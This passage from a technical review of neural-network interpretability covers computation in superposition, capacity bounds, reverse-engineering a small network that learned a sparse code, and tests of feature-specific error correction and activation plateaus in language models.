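4. Write the results into a new random code and use ReLUs to set each neuron to exactly 0 or 1.

The linear operations in the first two steps combine into one d × d matrix, and those in the last two combine into another, so the network never needs a layer with one neuron per feature. In universal AND, by contrast, each feature's connections don't depend on which ANDs it belongs to, and the two features of a pair share neurons only by chance.

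Output channels stop working for features that belong to many ANDs, because such a feature would send signals to a large part of the layer. The cutoff is m′^(1/4) ANDs per feature, or about 32 for a million functions. Features above this cutoff get random connections like those in universal AND. The hardest case pairs a common feature with a rare one and needs a mixture of the two methods. For features that belong to more than √m′ ANDs, this part of the network also has a neuron that shuts it down when two such features are active together.

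Computing m′ functions takes a network width of order √m′ log m′, which is 20,000 neurons for a million functions if constants are dropped. The final thresholding removes all the noise, so errors never build up from layer to layer. An engineer can check the network on every pair of inputs and draw new random connections if the check fails.

This result assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m. At k = 3 and a million features, that factor is about 480, so the layer would need more than one neuron per function. The construction shows that the lower bound is nearly tight for very sparse inputs, but it is not a realistic design for a language model. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* found that small networks trained on logical formulas do learn output channels.

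### Why the two results do not conflict

The following widths ignore constants, and the third column takes a million features or functions.

| Task | Width | Width for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | log m | 20 |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of m separate inputs | log⁸m/ε² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰/ε² |
| Compute any m′ ANDs in any order, lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | 4,500 |
| The same task, Adler and Shavit's network | √m′ log m′ | 20,000 |
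| Run a deep circuit with m features per step | m^(2/3)k² | 10,000 × k² |

Universal AND seems to break the lower bound. A million features have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and with that many functions as m′, the bound √(m′ log m′) is about 4.4 million neurons, but the calculation above gave only 5,500.

The two results concern different tasks. If the outputs may appear in any order, each choice of m′ ANDs is a set of m′ pairs. For a million ANDs of a million features, specifying one such set still takes about 20 million bits. But only one set contains every pair, so specifying it takes no bits. The weights of a universal AND layer therefore don't have to encode a choice of pairs, which is why random weights are good enough.

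The choice comes later, when something reads the layer. Reading "French AND dog" requires knowing which neurons the two features share, and the count for universal AND leaves out that information. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) makes it explicit by adding a readout layer with m² outputs and a separate weight from every neuron to each output. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to pass the chosen outputs on in superposition, so its own weights have to encode the choice.

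Shi and colleagues rule out another explanation, that one result allows small errors and the other does not. If every reading of an on-off feature has an error below 1/2, applying a threshold makes the readings exact.

### Counting parameters as well as neurons

An analyst estimating how much a layer can compute should therefore count its parameters as well as its neurons. In a transformer of width 4,096, a typical block of neurons has two weight matrices with a total of about 134 million weights. If each weight held two usable bits, the block could compute at most about 12 million freely chosen functions, regardless of how many directions its activations could represent.

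Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from single ANDs to whole networks. It describes how to pack T small networks, each with n parameters, into a large one when only k of them are active on any input. The large network needs about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithms, so doubling both its width and its number of neurons per layer makes room for about four times as many small networks. The method again relies on redundancy. Many neurons in the large network represent each neuron in a small one, and averaging over them removes most of the interference.

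According to a note added in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong but the main conclusions hold. A commenter had found that noise in the original design grows too much from layer to layer, the same problem that correction layers address.

These limits apply to what an architecture can be made to do, so they don't directly apply to one trained model. Adler and Shavit's bound holds for almost all the orders in their argument, but some functions have very short descriptions. A trained network whose functions follow a regular pattern could compute far more of them than the count suggests. The bound also doesn't establish how far engineers can compress a particular model, unless the model's task is as varied as the one in the proof.

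Hänni and colleagues estimate informally that a layer of width d can store and compute with roughly d² features, and they suggest that sparse autoencoder dictionaries should grow accordingly. At width 4,096, that would mean about 17 million latents. The estimate is a reasonable guide to scale, but they do not prove it for trained networks.

### Comparing AND probes with a random network

Hänni and colleagues prove that when inputs are sparse, a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its input features readable by a linear probe. So if a probe detects "French AND dog" in a layer's activations, the network may not have learned to compute that combination.

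We can read the AND of two features by taking the average output of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracting the average output of the neurons where the signs differ. Suppose the weights follow a standard normal distribution, the biases are zero and no other features are active. If both features are active, they reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons, which average 0.80, and partly cancel in the others, which average 0.33. If only one is active, both groups average 0.40. The difference is therefore 0.47 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so dividing it by 0.47 gives the AND.

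Other active features add noise to both groups, and a wide layer averages this noise out. The required width is of order 1/ε² for a fixed k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Random weights also work when the inputs are in superposition, even if the number of features is a large power of the width, because the layer doesn't have to recover each feature first.

The noise can still be large at realistic widths. Under a normal approximation, this readout's typical error at width 4,096 is about 0.09 with three active features and about 0.7 with 20. A trained probe could do better on a dataset in which only a few features vary, because it only has to correct for the interference in that dataset.

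Vaintrob and colleagues tested this on a small scale, with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. They trained one network on universal AND and another on the same task with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is active. They then replaced the first layer with random weights, froze it and trained only the readouts. The errors were comparably small for both tasks. They considered this weak evidence, because they didn't know how small an error should count as success.

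Newgas also found a similar pattern of readouts with a frozen random first layer. Training the first layer produced dense weights with just two values per neuron, unlike the sparse construction, but reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a finding by Sam Marks (2024) that linear probes can detect XORs of seemingly arbitrary features in language models. Such XORs can also mislead an analyst probing for a single feature. If feature 2 is never active in the training data, "feature 1" and "feature 1 XOR feature 2" always have the same value there, so the analyst cannot tell from that data which one the probe has learned. They have opposite values whenever feature 2 is active. Newgas calculates that, in the two-valued network, reading the XOR needs larger weights than reading feature 1, so a penalty on large weights would usually favour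 feature 1.

An analyst can check an AND probe by replacing the layer's weights with random ones, keeping the same inputs, and training a new probe on the same data. The inputs must stay the same because earlier layers may already have computed the AND. If the new probe does equally well, the original result is not evidence that the layer learned this combination in training. If the original probe does clearly better, that is better evidence, but later layers may still not use the AND. Checking whether they do requires the intervention test described earlier, with the two original features left unchanged.

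## Reverse-engineering a small network that learned a code

Theorists chose the weights in the constructions for computing in superposition, so those constructions don't show that training would find anything similar. This is easiest to check in a network small enough for an analyst to inspect every weight. Three papers from 2025 and 2026, all co-written by Stefan Heimersheim, study such networks on one toy problem, in which 50 neurons must compute 100 functions.

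### A network that seemed to beat its size

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) define the task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The input is the values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1 and most of them zero. For each value xᵢ, the network must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random embedding assigns each feature a unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries xᵢ through the network, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(xᵢ). The network then computes each output by projecting the result onto that feature's vector.

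Fifty neurons can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and output zero for the rest. When active, each of the remaining features has an average squared error of 1/6, since the error is zero when the input is negative and averages 1/3 when it is positive. The average over all 100 features is 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features alike, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

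Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network relied less on sparsity than superposition should. They used the network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components, and it found one component for each of the 100 functions. Another method, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), also split the input weights into 100 components but left the output weights as a single block. To judge between the two results, researchers needed an independent account of how the network worked.

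### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, with inner products of around 0.03. When the network reads output i, the residual connection therefore supplies xᵢ plus a little of every other active input, and the neurons have to cancel the extra amounts. This is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network, without a residual connection, on the target

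y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed, and zeros on the diagonal.

With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat a loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again. Bhagat and colleagues also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with M = 0, to test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. The loss immediately went back to about 0.083.

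Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect the result. Suppose only one input is active and its value is positive. The network has no biases, so its outputs are proportional to that input. The outputs for each feature, set to 1 in turn, form a 100 × 100 matrix that should be the identity. All the outputs pass through 50 neurons, so the matrix has a rank of at most 50, and its squared differences from the identity must add up to at least 50. Ignoring half the features gives exactly that total, so no way of sharing neurons can do better with squared error and one active input.

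Mixing changes the matrix that the network must match from I to I + M. Unlike the identity, I + M is larger in some directions than in others, so 50 neurons can capture more than half of it. A rough calculation for the original embedding, assuming that the neurons output zero on negative inputs, gives a loss of about 0.065, close to what the trained network achieved. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions in which I + M is largest. They also built weights by factorising M. These gave a loss below 0.083 but above the trained network's, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

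### Squared error and fourth-power error

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero. On average, two features were active at a time. With squared error as the loss, the network computed only half of the 100 features, but with the fourth power of the error, it computed all of them about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect as 4.

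They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean. For squared error, this ratio was 0.999, almost exactly what we would expect if half the errors were zero and the rest were equal. For the higher exponents, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly changed across ten random starts. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and also found that the choice between these two losses determined what kind of code formed.

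The rank argument helps explain why the exponent matters. Suppose that an active feature with value 1 produces an output of c. By the same reasoning as for the Welch bound, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs must then add up to at least c² on average. The total squared error is at least (1 − c)² + c², which is never below 1/2, the average for a network that ignores half the features. If the interference is spread evenly, the total fourth-power error is

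(1 − c)⁴ + c⁴/99,

which falls to about 0.006 at c = 0.82, while ignoring half the features still costs 1/2. The fourth power makes one large error very expensive and many small ones cheap. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 times the correct values. That is close to the prediction, although the calculation assumes one active feature and perfectly even interference.

So the network computes every feature, but it also produces small false outputs where the correct output is zero. These are typically at least 0.08 when one feature is fully on. The paper's plot of errors by feature omits them because it covers only inputs on which the feature itself is positive. The fourth-power loss includes them, and it is still 28 times as high for a network that ignores half the features as for the trained network.

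### Extracting the codewords

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim began with a histogram of the 5,000 input weights. The weights fell into two separate clusters, around 0.34 and −0.02. They defined a feature's codeword as the set of neurons to which that feature has large weights. Each codeword contained 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords shared about half a neuron on average.

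When a feature has the value 1, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. When the value is −1, the codeword's neurons output zero and the others receive only about 0.02, so the network's output stays near zero, as it should. If a second feature with value −1 shares a neuron with the first, the two cancel there, but at least four other neurons still carry the first feature.

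The swap test described earlier provides evidence that the network identifies features by their codewords, which the clusters alone don't show. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the output switched to the second feature every time. Differences in strength within a codeword therefore don't determine which feature the network outputs.

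They then compared the output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights and found a cosine of 0.996. Since the codewords overlap little, this pseudoinverse is close to a matched filter. The difference between the two sets of weights is still about 9 percent as long as the output weights, and replacing the trained output weights with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15 percent.

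### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

If this description is right, it should be enough to build a working network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the list of codewords and replaced all 10,000 weights using three numbers: one value for input weights inside a codeword, one for those outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 56 times for a network with random weights.

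They also replaced the learned codewords with designed ones of five neurons each, again using three numbers for the weights. In some of these codes, every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They reduced overlaps in some codes by repeatedly swapping a neuron between two codewords and keeping each swap unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps.

| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
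|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Equal use of neurons | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal use of neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Learned | 1.13 |

The best designed code slightly outperforms the learned one in this comparison. The neurons are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of them carry a given feature. The loss depends mainly on how many neurons each pair of codewords shares and how evenly the codewords use the neurons, and many different codes do well on both.

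Counting pairs of neurons suggests why five neurons is a good codeword length. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. If no two codewords share more than one neuron, each pair can appear in at most one codeword. A hundred codewords of five neurons use 1,000 pairs, which is within the limit. With six neurons each, they would use 1,500, so some codewords would have to share at least two neurons. Shorter codewords would overlap less, but each shared neuron would cause more interference. Two five-neuron codewords that share at most one neuron differ in at least eight positions.

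### What the three numbers leave out

Fitting every input weight separately while keeping the learned codewords lowered the relative loss from 1.13 to 1.05. Training the output weights while keeping the simplified input weights lowered it from 1.13 to 1.06. The trained network therefore gets some benefit from details in both its input and output weights.

Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, and the number of codewords per neuron accounts for about 67 percent of the variation among the large input weights. The smaller weights seem to protect overloaded neurons. But codeword count can't be the whole explanation, because the weights varied almost as much when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted them for a designed code that used all neurons equally.

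The mismatch with the pseudoinverse seems less important. A network trained from the start with its output weights fixed to a scaled pseudoinverse reached 1.05 times the original network's loss. So most of the 15 percent increase from the earlier replacement arose because the input weights had adapted to slightly different output weights.

The result does not depend on giving each feature its own input. With the random 1,000-dimensional embedding restored, the codewords had the same lengths and the swap test succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not look for codewords in it.

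### Reading codes from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, then read codes from the signs of the trained weights without recording any activations. In the earlier example with 16 neurons and eight clauses, each clause was a pair of inputs, and the network's single output had to be true if both inputs in at least one pair were on.

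The weights looked disordered until the researchers placed the columns for each pair side by side and separated the neurons by the sign of their output weight. On neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights. The neurons in this group where both weights were positive formed the pair's code. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, shared a code of six neurons. Negative biases made these neurons respond mainly when both inputs were on, much like the output channels that Adler and Shavit designed by hand. On neurons with negative output weights, the two inputs tended to have weights of opposite signs. These neurons responded when one input was on without its partner, and their response counted as evidence that the formula was false.

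Arranging the columns this way requires knowing the formula, but the researchers could also recover the formula from the weights. They took the absolute values of the input weights and matched each input with the input whose column correlated most with its own. This found nearly all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. The method assumes that the inputs come in pairs.

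With four inputs per clause, they could also predict when a network would run out of room for codes. In the case of 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 clauses, about half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on those neurons were positive, for a total of 256. A code needs all four inputs of a clause to have positive weights on the same neuron. That leaves room for about 64 such groups of four, or two per clause, and the trained networks had almost exactly two. Errors began to rise at about this number of clauses. The groups were also more common than in random matrices with similar shares of positive weights, so chance alone did not explain them.

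The networks for these four-input formulas began to fail once there were about as many clauses as neurons. They shared neurons between clauses but didn't compute many more functions than they had neurons. The network trained on fourth-power error is better evidence that training can produce computation in superposition.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit used another task to test how much of the computation the codes explain. Networks with 128 inputs and 128 neurons had to detect whether any four neighbouring inputs were all on. For each starting position, the researchers defined the code as all neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights from the four consecutive inputs beginning there. Codes averaged about 13 neurons. The decoder reported a position when every neuron in that position's code exceeded a threshold.

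Across 50 trained networks, this decoder gave the right yes-or-no answer more than 92 percent of the time. On 83 percent of inputs, it also found every position where four consecutive inputs were on, although the networks had never been trained to output these positions. But its false positive rate was 6.8 percent and its false negative rate was 7.7 percent, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 percent for the networks themselves. Some of this difference may be because the decoder ignores the neurons that provide evidence against a match.

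*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) follows similar codes through training. The final codes tended to grow where the random starting weights already had nearly the right signs. In one example, Bebchuk and Shavit kept only a quarter of the weights, reset them to their starting values and trained again. The smaller network reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for the full network, but learned different codes. This fits the success of the designed codes, since a task can have many good codes and training only has to find one. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

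### Applying the procedure to a language model

The histogram worked because each column of input weights belonged to a known feature. In a language model, an analyst would first have to multiply a layer's input weights by estimated feature directions. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested the equivalent step with known directions by mixing the inputs with a fixed matrix. The trained weights looked random, but multiplying them by the same matrix revealed the codes. For language models, they suggest using directions from a sparse autoencoder.

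Wrong directions could produce convincing codewords. Suppose an autoencoder replaced two orthogonal directions with their normalised sum, as in the earlier example of dogs and poodles. In the fourth-power network, the combined direction would have weights of about 0.23 on neurons that belong to only one of the two codewords, still well separated from the weights near zero. The analyst would find a clear codeword of about 11 neurons, but it would not be the codeword of either feature. They might notice that it was unusually long, but only if they knew the usual length.

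Having one layer also made the tests easier. The researchers knew what every output should be, so they could check whether a swap produced the right feature and measure how much worse a rebuilt network performed. In a language model, later layers transform the result, and nobody has a list of the functions each layer should compute. An analyst could rebuild one layer and measure the change in the model's predictions, but a small change might only mean that the layer mattered little for the test texts. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit propose working through deeper networks one layer at a time, but they don't yet have a reliable way to infer the features each layer passes to the next.

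The loss may be the hardest difference to deal with. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got opposite solutions from the same architecture by changing one exponent in the loss. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss doesn't specify how to penalise errors in individual features inside the model. So we can't tell from these experiments whether a language model's layers would spread errors over many features or ignore some features completely. The task may matter too, since Newgas found that networks trained on universal AND learned dense weights instead of sparse codewords.

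Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network for its original purpose, which is to test methods that split weights into components. They now know most of the mechanism that such a method should find. If a method can't recover the 100 codewords from this network, there is little reason to trust the components it finds in a language model.

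## Testing a language model for error correction

Hänni and colleagues argued that a deep network that computes with features in superposition has to remove interference before it builds up from layer to layer. If a language model does this, its response to a small error in its activations should depend on the error's direction. An analyst can test this prediction without being able to list the model's features.

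Suppose a layer has width 768, and later layers ignore any feature whose reading is below 1/3. An error of length 1 in a random direction typically changes each feature's reading by about 0.04, so later layers ignore it. An error of the same length along one feature's direction raises that feature's reading by 1, so later layers respond as though the feature were active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six language models for this pattern, which they call feature-specific error correction, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026).

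A decoder that replaces a damaged word with the nearest codeword behaves similarly. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and each has the value 0 or 1, so the four codewords are the corners of a square. An error along one direction changes the decoder's answer if it is longer than 1/2. An error split equally between the two directions must be longer than 0.71 to change it, because each part must exceed 1/2.

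The comparison with error-correcting codes is loose. Engineers space codewords far apart so that the decoder can correct large errors. In a network, however, switching on one more feature produces another valid activation, so correcting large errors along feature directions would erase real information. Most experiments on language models also measure whether later layers react to an error rather than whether they restore the original activation.

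### Redundancy as protection against dropout

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* gave an earlier account of error correction, which dealt with noise from outside the network. The noise is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction D of a layer's neurons to zero. Without redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the remaining information, so a network with capacity C keeps C(1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. With redundancy, each layer can rebuild the message from the surviving neurons, so the network can carry C(1 − D) through any number of layers. At 20 percent dropout and ten layers, the network keeps 80 percent of its capacity with redundancy and 11 percent without it. The redundant code spreads each input over several neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic.

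The proof compares dropout with an erasure channel, in which the receiver knows which symbols are missing. This is reasonable because a neuron whose output is exactly zero has probably been dropped. But erasures are easier to repair than errors. A code with minimum distance 2t + 1 can fill in 2t erasures but correct only t errors. Interference changes values without marking which ones are wrong, so a network could resist dropout and still fail to correct interference.

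The paper reports that a deep network trained to preserve its input under dropout avoided the exponential loss of information. It also examines the principal components of an image network's activations, the directions along which they vary most. A redundant linear code uses only some of the available dimensions, so the variance should drop sharply after a certain number of components. In the middle and later layers the variance did drop, more clearly with more dropout, but not in a sharp step, and the paper does not identify a specific code. Inputs that vary mainly in a few ways could also produce such a drop.

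### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested whether GPT-2 small corrects interference. They took activations near the start of the model and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. They used the term "activation plateau" for the region around a real activation where the predictions barely change.

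Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one text's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the first text's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. For texts with similar meanings, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually. Networks with random weights had no clear plateaus of stable output, and the boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models, so the architecture alone does not produce them. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used Gemma-2-9B as their main model.

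In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter with each layer. Holding the outputs of the feedforward blocks fixed removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. This is consistent with the theory that feedforward blocks perform error correction, but feedforward neurons could also make a network robust for other reasons.

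It has been harder to show that sensitivity depends on direction as the theory predicts. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 reacted sooner when an activation was moved towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this comparison was flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which has a large effect of its own. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the post's finding.

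Another result is hard to explain if activations are simple sums of features. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Even when they matched real activations in how often the latents were active and how much their directions overlapped, the plateaus around the artificial activations were weaker than those around real ones. If the network corrects each feature separately, any sparse sum of true features should have a plateau. Either the autoencoder's directions are wrong, or plateaus also depend on which features normally occur together.

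### Measuring the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare the sensitivity of two directions with that of their mixtures. They start with an activation a and a direction, remove any part of the direction that lies along a, and scale the rest to a unit vector u. They then rotate a towards u by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u.

This keeps the activation's length constant. At a given angle, every direction also removes the same amount of the original activation, which avoids the flaw Lee and Heimersheim found.

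They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the largest distance measured along the less responsive direction. A single threshold for all pairs had failed because some directions never reached it.

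Next, they made the two directions orthogonal and rotated activations towards mixtures of the form cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, with φ between 0 and 90 degrees. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles of the pure directions and α is that of the mixture, they choose the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ adjusts for one direction being more sensitive than the other. After this adjustment, mixing the directions makes no difference at p = 2, but above 2, mixtures have to go further to leave the plateau. For two equally sensitive directions, sin α has to be larger for an equal mixture than for either direction alone by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is an increase of 5 percent at p = 2.3 and 12 percent at p = 3. As p grows without limit, the increase approaches 41 percent, as it is for the decoder with codewords at the corners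 of a square.

### Why p = 2 cannot single out the features

The fitted equation assumes that the response to an error v depends on

w₁|⟨f₁, v⟩|ᵖ + w₂|⟨f₂, v⟩|ᵖ + …,

where the fᵢ are feature directions and the weights wᵢ give their sensitivities. With two orthogonal directions of equal weight and p = 2, this is proportional to the squared length of v in their plane. Rotating the two directions within the plane leaves it unchanged, so the response favours no particular pair of axes.

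Unequal weights make some directions more sensitive, but they can't make every feature stand out. Among errors of equal length, a quadratic function has only one local peak and a matching one in the opposite direction, unless several directions tie for the maximum. A network in superposition has more than d features, and each would need a separate peak near it.

In the earlier codebook of four features in three dimensions, with all weights equal to 1 and p = 2, a unit error along feature 1 scores 1.33, while an equal mixture of features 1 and 2 scores 1.67. The mixture is more sensitive than either feature because it overlaps strongly with feature 4. At p = 3, the mixture still scores slightly higher than feature 1. At p = 4, feature 1 scores 1.11 and the mixture 0.94, because a higher power gives more weight to one large component than to several small ones. An exponent above 2 can therefore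 favour every feature, but is not guaranteed to, especially when directions overlap this much.

### Results in six models

The main experiment used three kinds of candidate feature directions in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations for two matched sets of texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used the 33 most active latents of a published sparse autoencoder, and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

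The three controls were random directions, principal components, and averaged differences between randomly paired texts. The last control, which was the most demanding, gives directions with the statistics of real activations but no shared concept.

| Directions | Median p | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
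| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |

The contrastive directions differ clearly from the controls, though a median of 2.30 means that an equal mixture has to go only about 5 percent further. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval overlaps those of all three controls. MELBO also searches for peaks in the response, so we would expect a dip between two of its directions whether or not they are features.

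The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The researchers checked the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input. It has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 known features, two of which are active at a time. The true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, so the language models' true features could have higher exponents than the candidates do. The researchers chose the network's random weights and its activation function, which suppresses small values, in advance and fitted only two scaling factors. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect error correction, but not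 that training produces it. It also included no comparison network that was robust without correcting features.

### Could something else produce the exponent?

The choice of threshold does not seem to explain the result. Halving or doubling the threshold left the average exponent for contrastive directions above 2. Changing the layers, the measure of response or the source of the texts also left it above 2, as did adding the direction instead of rotating towards it. Across all these variations and the six models, the averages ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

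Saturation, where the response levels off as the error grows, is also an unlikely cause. If it happens after the effects of the two directions combine, it changes the size of the response, but the same mixtures still reach the threshold together, so p stays the same. If each direction's effect levels off separately, mixtures leave the plateau sooner and p falls below 2. For separate effects to give a p above 2, each must start slowly and then accelerate, as it would if the network filtered out small feature values.

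Normalisation layers rescale an activation by its overall length, which favours no feature, so they should affect contrastive directions and random differences alike. However, only the contrastive directions had exponents well above 2. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found nearly identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation layers. That model began as an ordinary GPT-2, so it may have learned a substitute for normalisation when its developers retrained it. Neither study measured p in a model without normalisation, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not measure it in an untrained model.

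Their controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, that later layers respond linearly and the effects of the two directions at the second-to-last layer have a cosine of −0.09. These effects would partly cancel when mixed, so an equal mixture would have to go about 5 percent further than either direction alone, just as at p = 2.3. Over the mixtures tested, the two predicted curves differ by less than 1 percent, so a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other.

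Reversing one of the two directions would be an easy way to distinguish between these explanations. If the effects had been slightly cancelling, they would now reinforce each other and the fitted exponent would drop to about 1.8, whereas feature-specific correction should still give a value above 2. Slight cancellation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it would have to occur in most pairs and in all six models, even though the sign of many contrastive directions is arbitrary ("he" minus "she" is as good a choice as the reverse).

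### Separating correction from general robustness

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may come from a general robustness that has nothing to do with interference. For example, a network might pull any unusual activation back towards the kind that ordinary text produces. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They measured where groups of layers push nearby activations together and where they spread them apart. Real activations lay in separate basins, where the layers push activations together, with a barrier between them where the layers spread activations apart, while pairs of artificial activations generally shared a basin. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths began to change in the same way as those of real ones.

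In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek texts each had their own basin. Finlayson and colleagues used these basins to switch the model from English to Chinese, choosing the size of each change so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, the share of non-Chinese tokens fell to 6.6 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed size. The basins therefore help predict what the model will do. They could also explain an exponent above 2 even if the model does not correct interference. Moving an activation along the contrastive direction for Chinese leads into the Chinese basin, but along a mixture of two such directions, the activation may have to move further before it reaches either basin.

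Two further results make the exponent harder to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, though they describe this work as preliminary. Ferreira da Silva later reported a test of directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. In Qwen3.6-27B, the exponent test classified these directions as non-features, although J-lens had seemed to work well in other ways. This result led the two researchers to trust both methods less.

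*In Search of Natural Features* (2026) measures correction more directly. It scores a direction by how much more a feedforward layer amplifies large values along it than small ones, as a noise gate does in sound recording. In a GPT-2 small without normalisation layers, autoencoder directions scored higher on average than ordinary activations, but they weren't peaks of the score. Searches started from more than 100,000 tokens all ended at the same four directions, associated with the word "the", blank spaces, continuations of words, and abstract nouns. A network that corrected thousands of features individually might be expected to have far more peaks.

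Layers can cancel one another's outputs, but this is also ambiguous evidence of error correction. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such cancellation in five of seven model families. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, which is different from removing interference.

A better test would measure the interference already present in ordinary activations. An error-correcting network should remove this interference, but a network that only pulls unusual activations back towards ordinary ones need not, because ordinary activations contain it too. An analyst could choose texts in which a feature is absent but others with overlapping directions are active, then follow the absent feature's false reading through the layers. If the network corrects errors, that reading should shrink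 relative to the readings of the active features, and holding the feedforward outputs at their average values should stop it from shrinking.

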